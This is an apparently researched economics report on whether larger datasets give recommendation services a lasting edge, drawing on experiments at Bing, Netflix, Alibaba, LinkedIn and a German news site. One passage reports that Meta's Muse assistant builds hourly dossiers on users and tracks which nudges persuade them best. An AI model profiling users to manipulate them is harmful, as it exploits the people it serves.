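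The supply of rare and new items also affects how much additional data improves accuracy. A film service with a few thousand titles and millions of customers soon has plenty of ratings for nearly every title, so further customers should add little. Services that offer short videos, news or second-hand goods keep receiving new items, much as a search engine keeps receiving new queries, and many of these items never attract a large audience. Diminishing returns and the importance of rare items probably carry over from search to recommendation, but the size of the gains does not. A click-through rate 1.3 points higher at Bing can't be used to estimate how much film recommendations would improve.

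*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment on visits to the homepage of a large German news site between December 2017 and May 2018. At each visit, the site randomly showed either the editor's page or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article from the roughly 80 on the page. The algorithm combined a reader's own past clicks with what everyone was reading at the time. For new readers, who had no past clicks, it used only what everyone was reading.

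Personal history made most of the difference. The editor did better with readers who had made up to three visits, and the algorithm overtook the editor at around five. For readers with 50 earlier visits, the algorithm's choices attracted 18.5% more clicks than the editor's. Further visits added almost nothing, although the most frequent readers had made more than a thousand. So a competitor would need about 50 visits from a reader to predict her choices nearly as well as the site she had used for years. Claussen and colleagues use this to explain why Chiou and Tucker had earlier found no loss of accuracy when search engines began to delete personal records after a few months. The search engines may already have had enough data on each user that the deleted records added little.

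The experiment also tests across-user learning. The number of daily visitors varied between about 430,000 and 750,000, and the researchers checked whether the algorithm did better on the day after a busy one. They looked at readers' first six visits, when the algorithm still relied heavily on other people's clicks. It did better for readers whose interests were close to the average, but not for readers with unusual interests.

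Nadel's argument implies the opposite, because someone with unusual tastes has the most to gain from a larger pool of possible matches. The difference probably arises because the algorithm used other readers' clicks to find out which subjects were popular at the time, not to find readers with similar tastes. More data about what is popular helps readers who like popular subjects. A system based on nearest neighbours or latent factors might have used the same clicks to help readers with unusual tastes. Busy days may also be unusual, since a big story attracts visitors and concentrates their interest. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how quickly a service learns about one person, but weaker evidence of what a larger customer base can add.

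The published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024), reports that the best combination of editor and algorithm increases clicks by up to 13%. In that combination, the editor serves the readers the site knows little about. A small service can therefore use human judgement to make up for some of its missing data, much as Pandora did with its analysts.

Amazon's sales forecasts also show how accuracy changes with more data, though they predict total demand for a product rather than a customer's taste. According to Schaefer and Sapi, Bajari and colleagues found that forecasts for a product improved as Amazon observed it for longer, with diminishing returns. Observing more products in the same category had no noticeable effect. Bajari and colleagues cautioned that the improvement might not be the causal effect of longer histories.

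### Scaling laws for industrial recommenders

The studies above ask what more data does for a given system. Engineers at large companies have a different question, which is how to divide a budget between data and a bigger model. They borrow their method from language models, where the prediction error falls predictably as a model and its training data grow. A common form of this scaling law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

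where $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the amount of training data. $E$ is the irreducible error. The other two terms are power laws, which means that multiplying the data by ten always divides the last term by the same number. The distance to the closest match is a power law too, with exponent $1/d$. Training costs rise roughly with $N \times D$, so a company with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a larger model and more data.

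Meta's HSTU and Wukong, two designs from 2024, helped bring this approach to recommendation. According to *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), they showed gains only along model size. Later work finds power laws more widely. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports experiments with more than 40 changes to the data, the model and the training method. Some changes improved predictions and others worsened them, but the error followed a power law in every case. Data and model size increased together in these experiments, so the curves do not separate their effects. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes the gains from computing as broadly power-law, but points out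 that recommendation models vary so much in design that each needs its own curve. A company with a better design may therefore get more accurate predictions from the same records.

Two papers estimate how much data a model of a given size should have. For text, the best ratio is about 20 units of data per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* estimates that the best ratio for records of user behaviour falls from 344 to 265 as computing increases. At a ratio of 300, a model with a billion parameters would need 300 billion units of data, compared with 20 billion for a language model of that size. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) also finds that recommendation needs more data than text does, but it reports that data should grow faster than the model as the computing budget grows, so the ratio should rise rather than fall.

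The reason given in the OpenOneRec report sounds paradoxical: data should grow faster because its returns diminish more quickly. The formula explains why. Minimising $L$ for a fixed value of $N \times D$ gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $C$ is the computing budget. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.2. With eight times the computing, the best model is twice as large and uses four times as much data. Because the data term shrinks slowly, it soon becomes the larger source of error, and the company has to add a great deal of data to bring it down.

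With these invented exponents, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data would have a data term 58% larger, since $10^{0.2}$ is about 1.58. It could rent more computers and build a bigger model, but that would reduce only the other term. Small databases would therefore be at a disadvantage if the OpenOneRec pattern held generally. One reason to doubt that it does is the opposite trend in the other paper. Another is that the OpenOneRec models started from a model that had already learned from other data, and the formula does not fully separate what that earlier training contributed.

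The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *LLaTTE* (2026), a study of advertising recommendations, compares several ways of using extra computing. Giving the model a longer history of each user brought the largest improvement per unit of computing, ahead of making the model deeper. Adding information about the content of the adverts made every other use of extra computing more effective. A company could have both kinds of data without having the most customers, because longer histories require customers who stay and descriptions of content can come from the items themselves.

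*Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) emphasizes data quality even more. It argues that flaws in raw records of clicks and purchases prevent language models from improving predictably as recommenders, and proposes training them on carefully constructed artificial data. Its claim that nobody had yet established a scaling law for recommendation seems to conflict with the curves in *LLaTTE* and the later papers. The narrower claim about language models may still hold, in which case a smaller company with cleaner data could outperform a larger one.

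The gains come from both more data and larger models, and using more of either takes more computing power. $D$ in these formulas is the amount of training data, not the number of customers. A company can double it by doubling its customers, by keeping twice as much of each customer's history or by collecting records for twice as long. Only the first is the advantage Nadel had in mind. To measure it, a company could train the same model on the records of all its customers, then on those of a random half and a random tenth, and compare the predictions for the same group of people. It would need to report the results for rare and new items separately, because an average over everything people watch could hide the gains for those items.

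## Whether data from several product markets improves recommendations

Nadel's third premise was that a database covering restaurants, films and holidays would predict better than one covering films alone, because people's tastes in different markets are related. Learning curves for search engines and news sites don't test this, since they measure the effect of more data about the same kind of item. Nadel didn't estimate how closely tastes are related. Even if they are closely related, data from other markets helps much less once a service has some history with the customer in the market at hand.

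### Using data twice and combining it

*Economies of scope in data aggregation* (Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2023) separates two things that people call "economies of scope in data". The first is re-use, where a firm that has collected its film customers' ages and postcodes can use them again to recommend restaurants, which saves the cost of collecting them twice. The second is aggregation, where combining data makes predictions more accurate. The paper describes a spreadsheet with a row for each person and a column for each thing known about them. Extra rows bring economies of scale, and extra columns bring economies of scope in aggregation, which Nadel's premise concerns.

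Data from another market tells a service more about its existing users only if some of them appear in that data. Suppose a restaurant service buys a film site's ratings. If the two have no users in common, the ratings show how films relate to each other but nothing directly about restaurants. If a user named Ruth is on both, the service learns something new about her, such as her love of *Rush Hour*. But it can't use that to recommend restaurants until it learns from other people who have rated both films and restaurants which restaurants go with such films.

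So the service needs Ruth's film history and a group of customers with records in both markets. Merging two databases with no customers in common would supply neither, and would improve predictions only if something else linked the items, such as written descriptions.

### What film taste reveals about restaurant taste

Suppose Ruth has used the film service for years and now tries a restaurant service with the same owner. Suppose also that taste in each market can be measured on a single scale, such as how adventurous a person is, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two tastes. If the firm knows Ruth's film taste exactly, it can remove a share $\rho^2$ of its uncertainty about her restaurant taste, measured as variance. That share is 9% if the correlation is 0.3 and 49% if it is 0.7.

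Ruth then starts to rate restaurants. Each rating is her taste plus random noise, and suppose that the noise also has a variance of 1, so that each rating is as noisy as tastes are varied. With independent evidence of this kind, the reciprocals of the variances add up. After $n$ ratings, the remaining uncertainty is

$$\frac{1}{1+n} \ \text{without the film data,} \qquad \frac{1}{\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}+n} \ \text{with it.}$$

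The film data therefore removes this share of whatever uncertainty the restaurant ratings have left:

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n(1-\rho^2)}$$

| Restaurant ratings so far | Removed by film data if correlation is 0.3 | Removed by film data if correlation is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 32% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Ten restaurant ratings on their own remove 91% of the original uncertainty. By the same arithmetic, complete knowledge of Ruth's film taste removes about as much uncertainty as a tenth of one restaurant rating if the correlation between the two tastes is 0.3, and about as much as one rating if it is 0.7. It would match ten ratings only if the correlation were above 0.95.

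The correlations are invented, and real taste has more than one dimension, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Data from other markets helps most at cold start, and the benefit lasts longer when customers build up a history slowly. Somebody who orders dinner twice a week gives a restaurant service ten data points in five weeks, while somebody who takes one long holiday a year needs ten years to give a holiday service as many. Data about films and restaurants might therefore help a service recommend holidays for years.

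### Tests on people new to a market

Engineers call this practice cross-domain recommendation, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) presents it as a way to cope with sparse data and cold starts. The most useful experiment here is from LinkedIn, because it reports the gain separately for new and established users. In *Quantizing Intent*, Choi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether members' behaviour in the news feed helps predict which adverts they will click. Members react to the feed far more often than they click adverts, so a person with almost no advertising history may have a long history in the feed.

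The researchers first summarised each member's past year of feed activity as a long list of numbers. They then found the nearest of 1,024 typical lists, recorded its code, subtracted it, and repeated the procedure twice on what was left. The first of the three resulting codes gave a rough type of person, and the other two refined it. The researchers trained the advertising model on 60 days of records to learn how each code related to clicks, then tested it on the following day.

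The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks an advert the person clicked above one they didn't. Data from the other part of the site raised the AUC by 1.522% for members with almost no advertising history. The gain was 0.874% for infrequent users of adverts and 0.131% for frequent users. LinkedIn keeps the actual AUC values confidential, but if the AUC had been 0.700 in each group, it would have risen to about 0.711 for members with almost no advertising history and 0.701 for frequent users.

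Small gains in AUC can be worth a lot of money on a large advertising system. Still, the feed and the adverts are parts of one website, and both reflect members' working lives, so they are probably more closely related than films and restaurants.

Most academic experiments report far larger gains, but these need careful interpretation. Researchers usually take people with records in two markets, hide everything some of them did in one market, and predict it from what they did in the other. *EviSnap* (2026) describes such a test in all six directions between books, films and music on Amazon, with the test customers' reviews removed from the item descriptions so that the answers can't leak into the predictions.

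*MARCO* (2025) reports one of these tests on four Amazon markets. A method that tailors the transfer to each person had an error 71% lower than a method using only data from the target market. But the second method was easy to beat because the researchers had deleted the test customers' records, leaving it with no information about them.

*Personalized Multi-Interest Modeling for Cross-Domain Recommendation to Cold-Start Users* (2026) reports results from Douban, a Chinese site where people rate films, books and music from one to five stars. The method that used only book data missed the true rating by 4.36 stars on average, while three older methods that also used film ratings missed by about 2.3. The gap is weak evidence that film data helps, because all four methods did worse than always guessing three stars, which can never miss by more than two. A better baseline would be the book's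 average rating, which a bookshop can use even for a customer it knows nothing about.

The same experiment gives more useful evidence about people who appear in both databases. The researchers hid the book ratings of 20% of these people in one version and 80% in another, training on the rest each time. Hiding 80% left far fewer people from whom to learn how film and book tastes are related, and the errors of the three older methods were 32% to 49% higher. It also left less data about the books, so the smaller overlap may not be the only cause. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) also suggests that overlap may matter. It reports larger gains on Douban and on a company's own data than on Amazon, perhaps because fewer of the Amazon customers appear in both markets.

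These tests probably overstate the benefit of data from several markets, for two reasons. First, the "newcomers" are people who were active in both markets, and someone who reviews both films and books may have more consistent tastes than someone who only watches films. Second, researchers tend to pair closely related markets. *Hierarchical Quantization with Domain-Adaptive Sparse Routing for Generative Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2026), for example, pairs clothing with sports goods, electronics with phones, and books with films. Nadel had in mind restaurants and holidays, whose link to films is probably weaker.

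### When a second market makes predictions worse

Data from one market can also worsen predictions in another, which researchers call negative transfer. Go back to Ruth, and write $F$ for her film taste. If the true correlation is 0.3, the best guess at her restaurant taste is $0.3F$. A service that uses some other weight $b$ has an expected squared error of

$$1 - 2b\rho + b^2$$

With $b = 0.3$ the error is 0.91, the same 9% improvement as before. With $b = 0.7$ it is 1.07, so the service predicts 7% worse than if it had ignored her films. Any weight above 0.6, twice the true correlation, gives a larger error than ignoring them.

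A service might get the weight wrong because too few of its customers have records in both markets. Suppose it describes film taste with 50 latent factors, which together could explain 9% of the variation in restaurant taste. An ordinary regression would need more than 500 people with both kinds of record to predict better than a service that ignored films. With fewer people, errors in estimating the 50 weights would hurt its predictions more than the film data helped. A large firm easily has enough such customers, and many medium-sized firms would too. This part of the advantage therefore levels off early, but only a firm Ruth has dealt with can use her own film history.

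Negative transfer can also occur when a firm has plenty of data, if the data is mostly from one market. For example, a model might give each person a single position for both films and restaurants, and the firm might have 100 film ratings for every restaurant rating. The fitting procedure minimises the total error, nearly all of which comes from films, so it will produce a position that is slightly better for films even if it is worse for restaurants. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* reports negative transfer in methods that train one model on several tasks.

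The usual remedy is to let markets share part of a model and keep the rest separate. A simple version gives Ruth a common position plus a correction for restaurants, with a penalty on large corrections. If her restaurant ratings agree with her film ratings, the correction stays near zero. If they clash, it grows until the films hardly count. Larger systems apply the same idea in other ways:

- *Hierarchical Quantization with Domain-Adaptive Sparse Routing* uses a router that activates only some parts of the model, depending on the market. Clothing and sports goods can then share some parts without having to share all of them.
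- *MARCO* gives each market its own learning agent, and the agents adjust how much they transfer for each person. This did better than a single agent.
- At LinkedIn, the numbers attached to each feed code start at random and change only in ways that help to predict advert clicks. The engineers never tell the model that the feed and the adverts must agree.

These remedies are less effective for new customers, who need them most. Ruth's correction can grow only once she has rated some restaurants. On her first visit, the service has to rely on how other people's tastes in films relate to their tastes in restaurants, and if she is an exception, its recommendations will mislead her. Data from a second market is most useful during this cold start, but that is also when the service is least able to tell that the data doesn't apply.

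### Adding a third market, and a tenth

A firm such as Amazon operates in dozens of markets, and weak clues from each might add up, depending on how much they overlap. If five markets each correlated 0.3 with restaurant taste and were uncorrelated with one another, together they would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a newcomer. If they also correlated 0.3 with one another, five would remove only 20% and ten would remove 24%, and the total could never exceed 30%, however many markets were added. The gains shrink because the first nine markets have already revealed much of what the tenth reveals about Ruth.

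Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues measured something close to this, though for health instead of taste. Using pooled Dutch health and health-related data, they kept the number of people constant and gave several machine learning models more and more variables to predict health outcomes. A 1% increase in the number of variables raised accuracy by 0.087% to 0.132%. If that rate held throughout, doubling the variables would raise accuracy by roughly 6% to 10%. The gain was larger when the variables were less correlated with each other, as the example above suggests.

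One of their results is more favourable to Nadel. Returns increased until about three-quarters of the variables were included, then diminished. In the simple correlation example, by contrast, each additional market helps less than the one before. Returns may have increased because variables can change each other's meaning. For example, going to a family restaurant suggests one thing about a customer who buys school uniforms and another about a customer who doesn't, so the two records together may reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. If so, a service that combined data from only two or three markets would miss most of the benefit.

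The findings from Dutch health records may not carry over to shopping, however. Variables that describe a person's body and circumstances all bear on the same outcome, whereas a taste in garden furniture may be unrelated to anything else the person buys. Bajari and colleagues found that sales forecasts at Amazon did not become more accurate when they drew on histories from several product markets. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues cite this result and attribute it to weak complementarity between the markets. The forecasts concerned total demand, so the result does not show whether a person's purchases in one market help to predict the same person's purchases in another.

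Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues also describe a model by Calzolari and colleagues, in which the firm that runs a data pool prefers contributors that are neither close competitors nor from entirely unrelated markets. This fits the correlation example, where the most useful new source is related to what is being predicted but not redundant with the data the service already has. It also suggests limits to how much a recommendation service would gain from expanding into more markets. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues note that even where a wide pool is best, several firms could share it.

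### Language models as recommenders

Language models learn about many product markets from text, including plot summaries, restaurant reviews and forum posts in which people list their favourites. A model can learn from these what the film *Heat* is like and, less precisely, what else its fans enjoy, without any record of who watched what. Because words such as "loud", "cheap" and "old-fashioned" describe both restaurants and films, the model can also connect the two markets even if no customers have rated both.

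A language model is most useful at cold start. On her first visit, Ruth can tell it that she likes quick, silly comedies and can't stand anything mournful, and it can use that to recommend films. A conversation takes her less effort than a search form would. The model can also judge a new film from its description, as content filtering does.

For established customers, records of behaviour have the advantage. The LinkedIn experiment allows a partial comparison, because Choi and colleagues tried three sources of information about each member:

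| What the advertising model received | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Profile text, read by a language model | 0.036% |
| Profile text, read by a language model further trained on members' activity | 0.107% |
| The member's own activity in the feed | 0.213% |

The member's own behaviour added about six times as much as the profile text. Training the language model on other members' activity closed part of the gap, even though its only input about the member was still the profile. This is across-user learning, because the model learned how people with similar profiles tend to behave.

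These gains were added to those of a system that already used each member's advertising history, so they don't compare a language model with a collaborative filter alone. A LinkedIn profile also lists job titles and skills, which may predict advert clicks less well than a paragraph about someone's favourite films would predict their next film. But the correlation example predicts the same ranking. Ruth's description of herself plays the same role as her film history did. Even if it removed 49% of the uncertainty about her on the first day, it would remove only 8% of what remained after ten ratings.

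Language models affect competition differently from a second market's data, because a rival can obtain a language model. LinkedIn built its two profile readers on Llama and Qwen, models that Meta and Alibaba released for others to use. A start-up can do the same and make tolerable recommendations to its first customer, which it could not do with a small preference database. The leader can use the same models and will still have more records of behaviour to train them on. Language models therefore make it easier to enter the market, but they do not remove the leader's advantage with rare items and long-standing customers.

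### Assistants that see across accounts

Nadel mentioned another way to build a database covering many markets. Hagel and Singer had proposed "infomediaries", firms that would collect a customer's data on the customer's behalf from everywhere that person shopped. The personal assistants of 2026 come close to this. According to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), Meta's Muse can order groceries online or ring customer service for its user. OpenAI's equivalents, called dots, each have their own computer and work across the apps that their user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

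*Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (TIME, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such an assistant records, drawing on Muse's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. It infers goals that the user has not stated. It also tracks which kinds of prompts the user responds to. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges late in the evening. A film service's data show what Ruth watched, and Muse's may also show whom she watched it with and how best to persuade her to watch another film.

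OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that dots start with what ChatGPT already remembers and then learn how the user likes to work. Depending on the user's plan and region, that memory can draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives an example that crosses markets, in which the system uses a person's dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search.

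Such an assistant has less need to guess a customer's taste in one market from her taste in another. If Ruth's inbox holds receipts from ten years of restaurant bookings, the assistant has direct evidence of her restaurant taste on the day she installs it. A receipt is weaker evidence than a rating because it doesn't show whether she enjoyed the meal, but several receipts from the same restaurant suggest that she did. In the earlier example, ten ratings removed 91% of the uncertainty and her films removed 9%. An assistant's broad data is valuable mainly because it includes the customer's history with other firms in the same market.

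Much of this evidence isn't exclusive to the first assistant, because the receipts stay in Ruth's inbox and she can connect a rival assistant to the same account. But the rival lacks the first assistant's notes and its record of which suggestions she accepted.

Users can move some of that data to another service. Muse will export a copy of its files on request, according to TIME, and OpenAI lets people export their ChatGPT conversations and account data. The summary of memories that ChatGPT displays omits details that the system can use, so somebody who copied only the summary would lose them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026) reports that Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, while Anthropic's Claude accepts a summary of memories. The same article describes Selective Memory, a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that flags sensitive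 conversations in an exported file so that users can choose what to take. It runs on the user's device but requires some technical skill to install.

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which works on moving data between services, has written a common format for such exports, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. The format is meant to let people change services without losing their history. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that companies still have a financial incentive to use users' own data to trap them.

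An assistant's notes are in one respect easier to move to a rival than a film service's profile. Any language model can use a note in plain English that Ruth likes light films and hates late dinners, but a rival can't use her position of +3 and +1 on two latent factors if its model has different factors.

When users leave with an export of their data, it doesn't include what the company has learned from everyone else. Meta says it doesn't share a user's Muse data with its advertising system or with other people's assistants. But Muse is instructed to remove names and pass on general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, and Meta confirmed to TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product. OpenAI may also train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user switches this off.

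Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time, rather than from network scale alone. If so, personal AI assistants rely mostly on within-user learning, and letting users export what an assistant has learned about them in a usable form would remove most of the barrier to switching. Exports would help much less if what an assistant learns across users mattered more than what it stores about each one, or if a company that also owned the user's email service or online store denied rival assistants access to it. Such a refusal is one way for dominance to spread to a connected market.

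## Whether better recommendations win customers

A larger database wins customers only if people notice its better predictions and choose the service because of them. Clicks on recommendations, total use of a service, and people's choice between services are easy to confuse. If Ruth already plans to watch *Airplane!* and her film service puts it at the top of her screen, she may click on it there instead of searching for it. The service records a successful recommendation, but she would have watched the film anyway. If a recommendation gets her to watch a film on an evening when she would otherwise have read a book, her total use rises. But she might have kept her subscription without it, in which case the recommendation didn't win or keep a customer.

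### A day without personal data at Alibaba

The most dramatic figures come from an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and a companion paper, *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues), covers how the same customers used the shop's search engine.

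On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, the researchers randomly divided 555,800 customers into two groups. One group saw the usual homepage recommendations. For the other, the algorithm could use data about products and sellers but not customer data such as age, past clicks or past purchases, so it recommended whatever was popular. The search engine worked as usual for both groups.

Without personal data, the click-through rate on the homepage recommendations fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, and spending through those recommendations fell by 81%. USC Marshall's summary, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), and an abstract in Harvard Business Review (2024) both give the 81% as a decline in purchases, without saying that it covers only purchases through the homepage recommendations. Customers spent far more through search than through those recommendations, and spending through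 search rose. The table sets the first group's combined spending through the two channels at 100.

| | With personal data | Without personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending through homepage recommendations | 13 | 2 |
| Spending through search | 87 | 93 |
| Total | 100 | 95 |

Search therefore made up for about 53% of the lost spending. That estimate is very imprecise, because a few expensive purchases can sway the average. Its 95% confidence interval runs from no recovery to slightly more than the whole loss. The number of orders is a steadier measure. Search made up for about 40% of the lost orders, and total orders through the two channels fell by about 9%. Personal data therefore raised total orders by only about a tenth, although it quadrupled the click-through rate on recommendations.

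Many customers who turned to search already knew what they wanted. Yuan and colleagues identified the category each customer had clicked on most over the previous month without buying anything. When products from that category became scarce on the homepage, customers looked at 10% more of them in search, and their search terms became longer and more specific. When other categories became scarce, customers didn't search for them noticeably more.

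But recommendations also gave people new ideas. The popular products included far more groceries and furniture, so the second group saw more than four times as many of these on the homepage. They then looked at 26% more of them in search, often searching with general terms. This suggests that accurate recommendations matter most to people with nothing specific in mind, which fits Nadel's view of collaborative filtering.

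Removing personal data also changed which sellers customers saw. According to CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Sun teaches, the number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the places. Views of small and medium-sized sellers' products fell by 54% and their sales by 90%. Leading sellers' views fell by 27% and their sales by 79%. According to the abstract in Harvard Business Review, larger sellers received more exposure. Their number of views fell, but their share rose, from about 76% to 83% if the two groups account for all views.

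This is concentration among the sellers on one platform. It doesn't show that one platform would take the market, though it could contribute to that indirectly. Small sellers depend most on personalised recommendations, so they have the most reason to join the platform that makes the best ones, and their products may then attract more customers. The experiment lasted one day and could not show whether sellers or customers would move to another platform.

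The experiment also removed far more data than a smaller competitor would lack. A shop with a tenth of Alibaba's customers would still know what each of its customers had clicked on and bought. The 81% mostly measures the value of having any data about a customer, which is closer to within-user learning than to the advantage of having more customers.

USC Marshall reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, people from smaller towns, and newer customers. Although the shop had less history on newer customers, they may rely more on the homepage because they are less used to searching, and Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better. Newer customers are also less attached to any one shop, so they may be the most likely to leave over poor recommendations.

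### How much more people watch on Netflix

A film service's homepage shows people things they might have watched anyway, so counting clicks on recommendations exaggerates how much they matter. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effect of Netflix's recommendations from what viewers would have watched without them. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it.

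They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. In simplified form, their model gives title $j$ the following appeal to person $i$ on day $t$:

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it} \cdot B_j + \beta_{jr} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

$B_j$ is the title's position on a set of latent factors, and $A_{it}$ is the person's taste on those factors, which the model estimates from everything they have watched so far. $\beta_{jr}$ is the boost the title gets from appearing in part $r$ of the homepage, or zero if it doesn't appear there. The last term is random. People can also watch nothing, and the study measures engagement as the chance that they watch something on a given day.

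Netflix varies its recommendations slightly at random in order to learn, and the researchers used this variation to estimate the boost. They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million people each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more titles of a chosen kind, such as films, and fewer of the rest. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what viewers did.

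In the researchers' model, a person who receives a recommendation is much more likely to watch the title than an average person who does not. About 51% of that gap would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix picks people who already like that sort of title. Another 7% is the effect the recommendation would have on anybody. The remaining 42% arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who respond more strongly than average. Moderately popular titles gain most from this targeting, since almost everyone already knows the biggest hits, and the audience for the most obscure titles may be too hard to find.

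Zielnicki and colleagues then simulated the same people's viewing with simpler recommendations. Matrix factorisation, the latent-factor method that Koren and colleagues described in 2009, would reduce engagement by 4%. Showing everyone the same list of the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and random recommendations would reduce it by 16%. For someone who watches on 20 days a month, these losses would be about 0.8, 2.4 and 3.2 days.

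The 4% may overstate progress since 2009, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation. The simulations could also understate the losses, because they assume that viewers trust the worse recommendations as much as the current ones. Real viewers would probably learn to ignore the worse ones.

These figures compare algorithms, not databases of different sizes, but the popularity list gives a rough idea of how much engagement a competitor could lose for lack of data. A service with too little data to personalise anything can still work out which titles are popular. The model implies that such a service, with Netflix's catalogue and subscribers, would have about 12% less engagement. A competitor with enough data for some personalisation should lose less.

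The researchers did vary the amount of data used to fit their model. With about 1% of the two million users, the model did nearly 60% worse at predicting how viewers switch between titles. It needed about 600,000 users, or 30%, to outperform a version that relied mainly on human descriptions of the titles. The returns to more data were large but diminishing. However, this tests how well economists can predict viewing, and a recommender might need more or less data.

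Everyone in the study already subscribed to Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues cite earlier research linking engagement to long-term retention, but part of that link probably exists because keen film fans both watch more and stay subscribed longer. Someone who watches on 19 days a month instead of 20 may never think of cancelling. Competitors also differ in price and in the films they offer, and either difference could matter more to a customer than one extra day of viewing a month.

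### Paying Google users to try Bing

The best evidence on how people choose a service comes from web search. Allcott and colleagues tested how much people's choice of search engine depends on the quality of its results. Their analysis of Bing's logs had implied that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate by 1.3 percentage points. In spring 2024, they had 2,354 Americans install a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop computer. The analysis covers 1,461 of them, who had used one search engine consistently and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of the participants used Google, and the researchers randomly divided these users into four groups.

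| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Gave instructions about bookmarks | Bing's share stayed at about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of the searches of those who switched after two months |
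| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | Bing's share during the trial was 31%, 64% or 74%, and 33% of those who switched kept it |

Almost nobody chose Bing when simply asked, but after a paid trial, a third of those who had switched kept it, even though the payments had stopped and the researchers had shown them how to switch back. The trial also narrowed the gap between their ratings of Google's and Bing's overall quality by about a third. In a later survey of people who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Many Google users seem to have underestimated Bing because they had never used it. Bing users who tried Google learned much less, probably because most of them already knew Google.

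The researchers then tested the link between accuracy and choice by making Bing worse. For half of the Google users in the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page of Bing. This reduced the click-through rate on the top result from about 24% to 8%. The results people clicked had originally ranked about fifth on average, instead of first or second. Users who saw the reversed order also rated Bing's results as less relevant than those who saw the normal order did. Trying Bing normally raised Google users' ratings of its relevance, but the reversal cancelled out the whole increase, so they had apparently expected Bing's normal results to be almost this bad.

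Yet the reversal reduced Bing's market share by only 3.4 percentage points among those who had accepted the offer. The standard error is 2.9, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 9 points to a small gain. Allcott and colleagues point to similar evidence from a US court's 2024 ruling on Google. Google's internal experiments suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

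On a rough calculation, the extra data might matter little. The reversal lowered the click-through rate by 15.3 points, whereas Google's data would raise it by 1.3. If people respond in proportion, Google's data would increase Bing's share in this group by about 0.3 points, or about 0.8 if the reversal's true effect on share was 9 points. The response might not be proportional, and people willing to try Bing for $10 may differ from other users. Still, the response would have to be far from proportional for the data to be decisive.

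### Defaults, inattention and mistaken beliefs

Allcott and colleagues considered three kinds of friction that might explain Google's share if small differences in accuracy don't: the effort of switching, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality. Few Google users switched even when the researchers helped them to, so the effort hardly matters. Inattention matters much more. In the default change group, many people kept using Bing for weeks after the two days they had been paid for. When the researchers asked some of them why, 38% said they wanted to keep it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

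From these patterns the researchers estimated that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning that they keep whatever search engine their browser came with. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 41%. Write $\varphi$ for this share of users and $S$ for the share of everyone else who would pick Bing. Ignoring the tiny cost of switching, Bing's share on a browser is

$$(1-\varphi)S \ \text{if Google is the default,} \qquad \varphi + (1-\varphi)S \ \text{if Bing is.}$$

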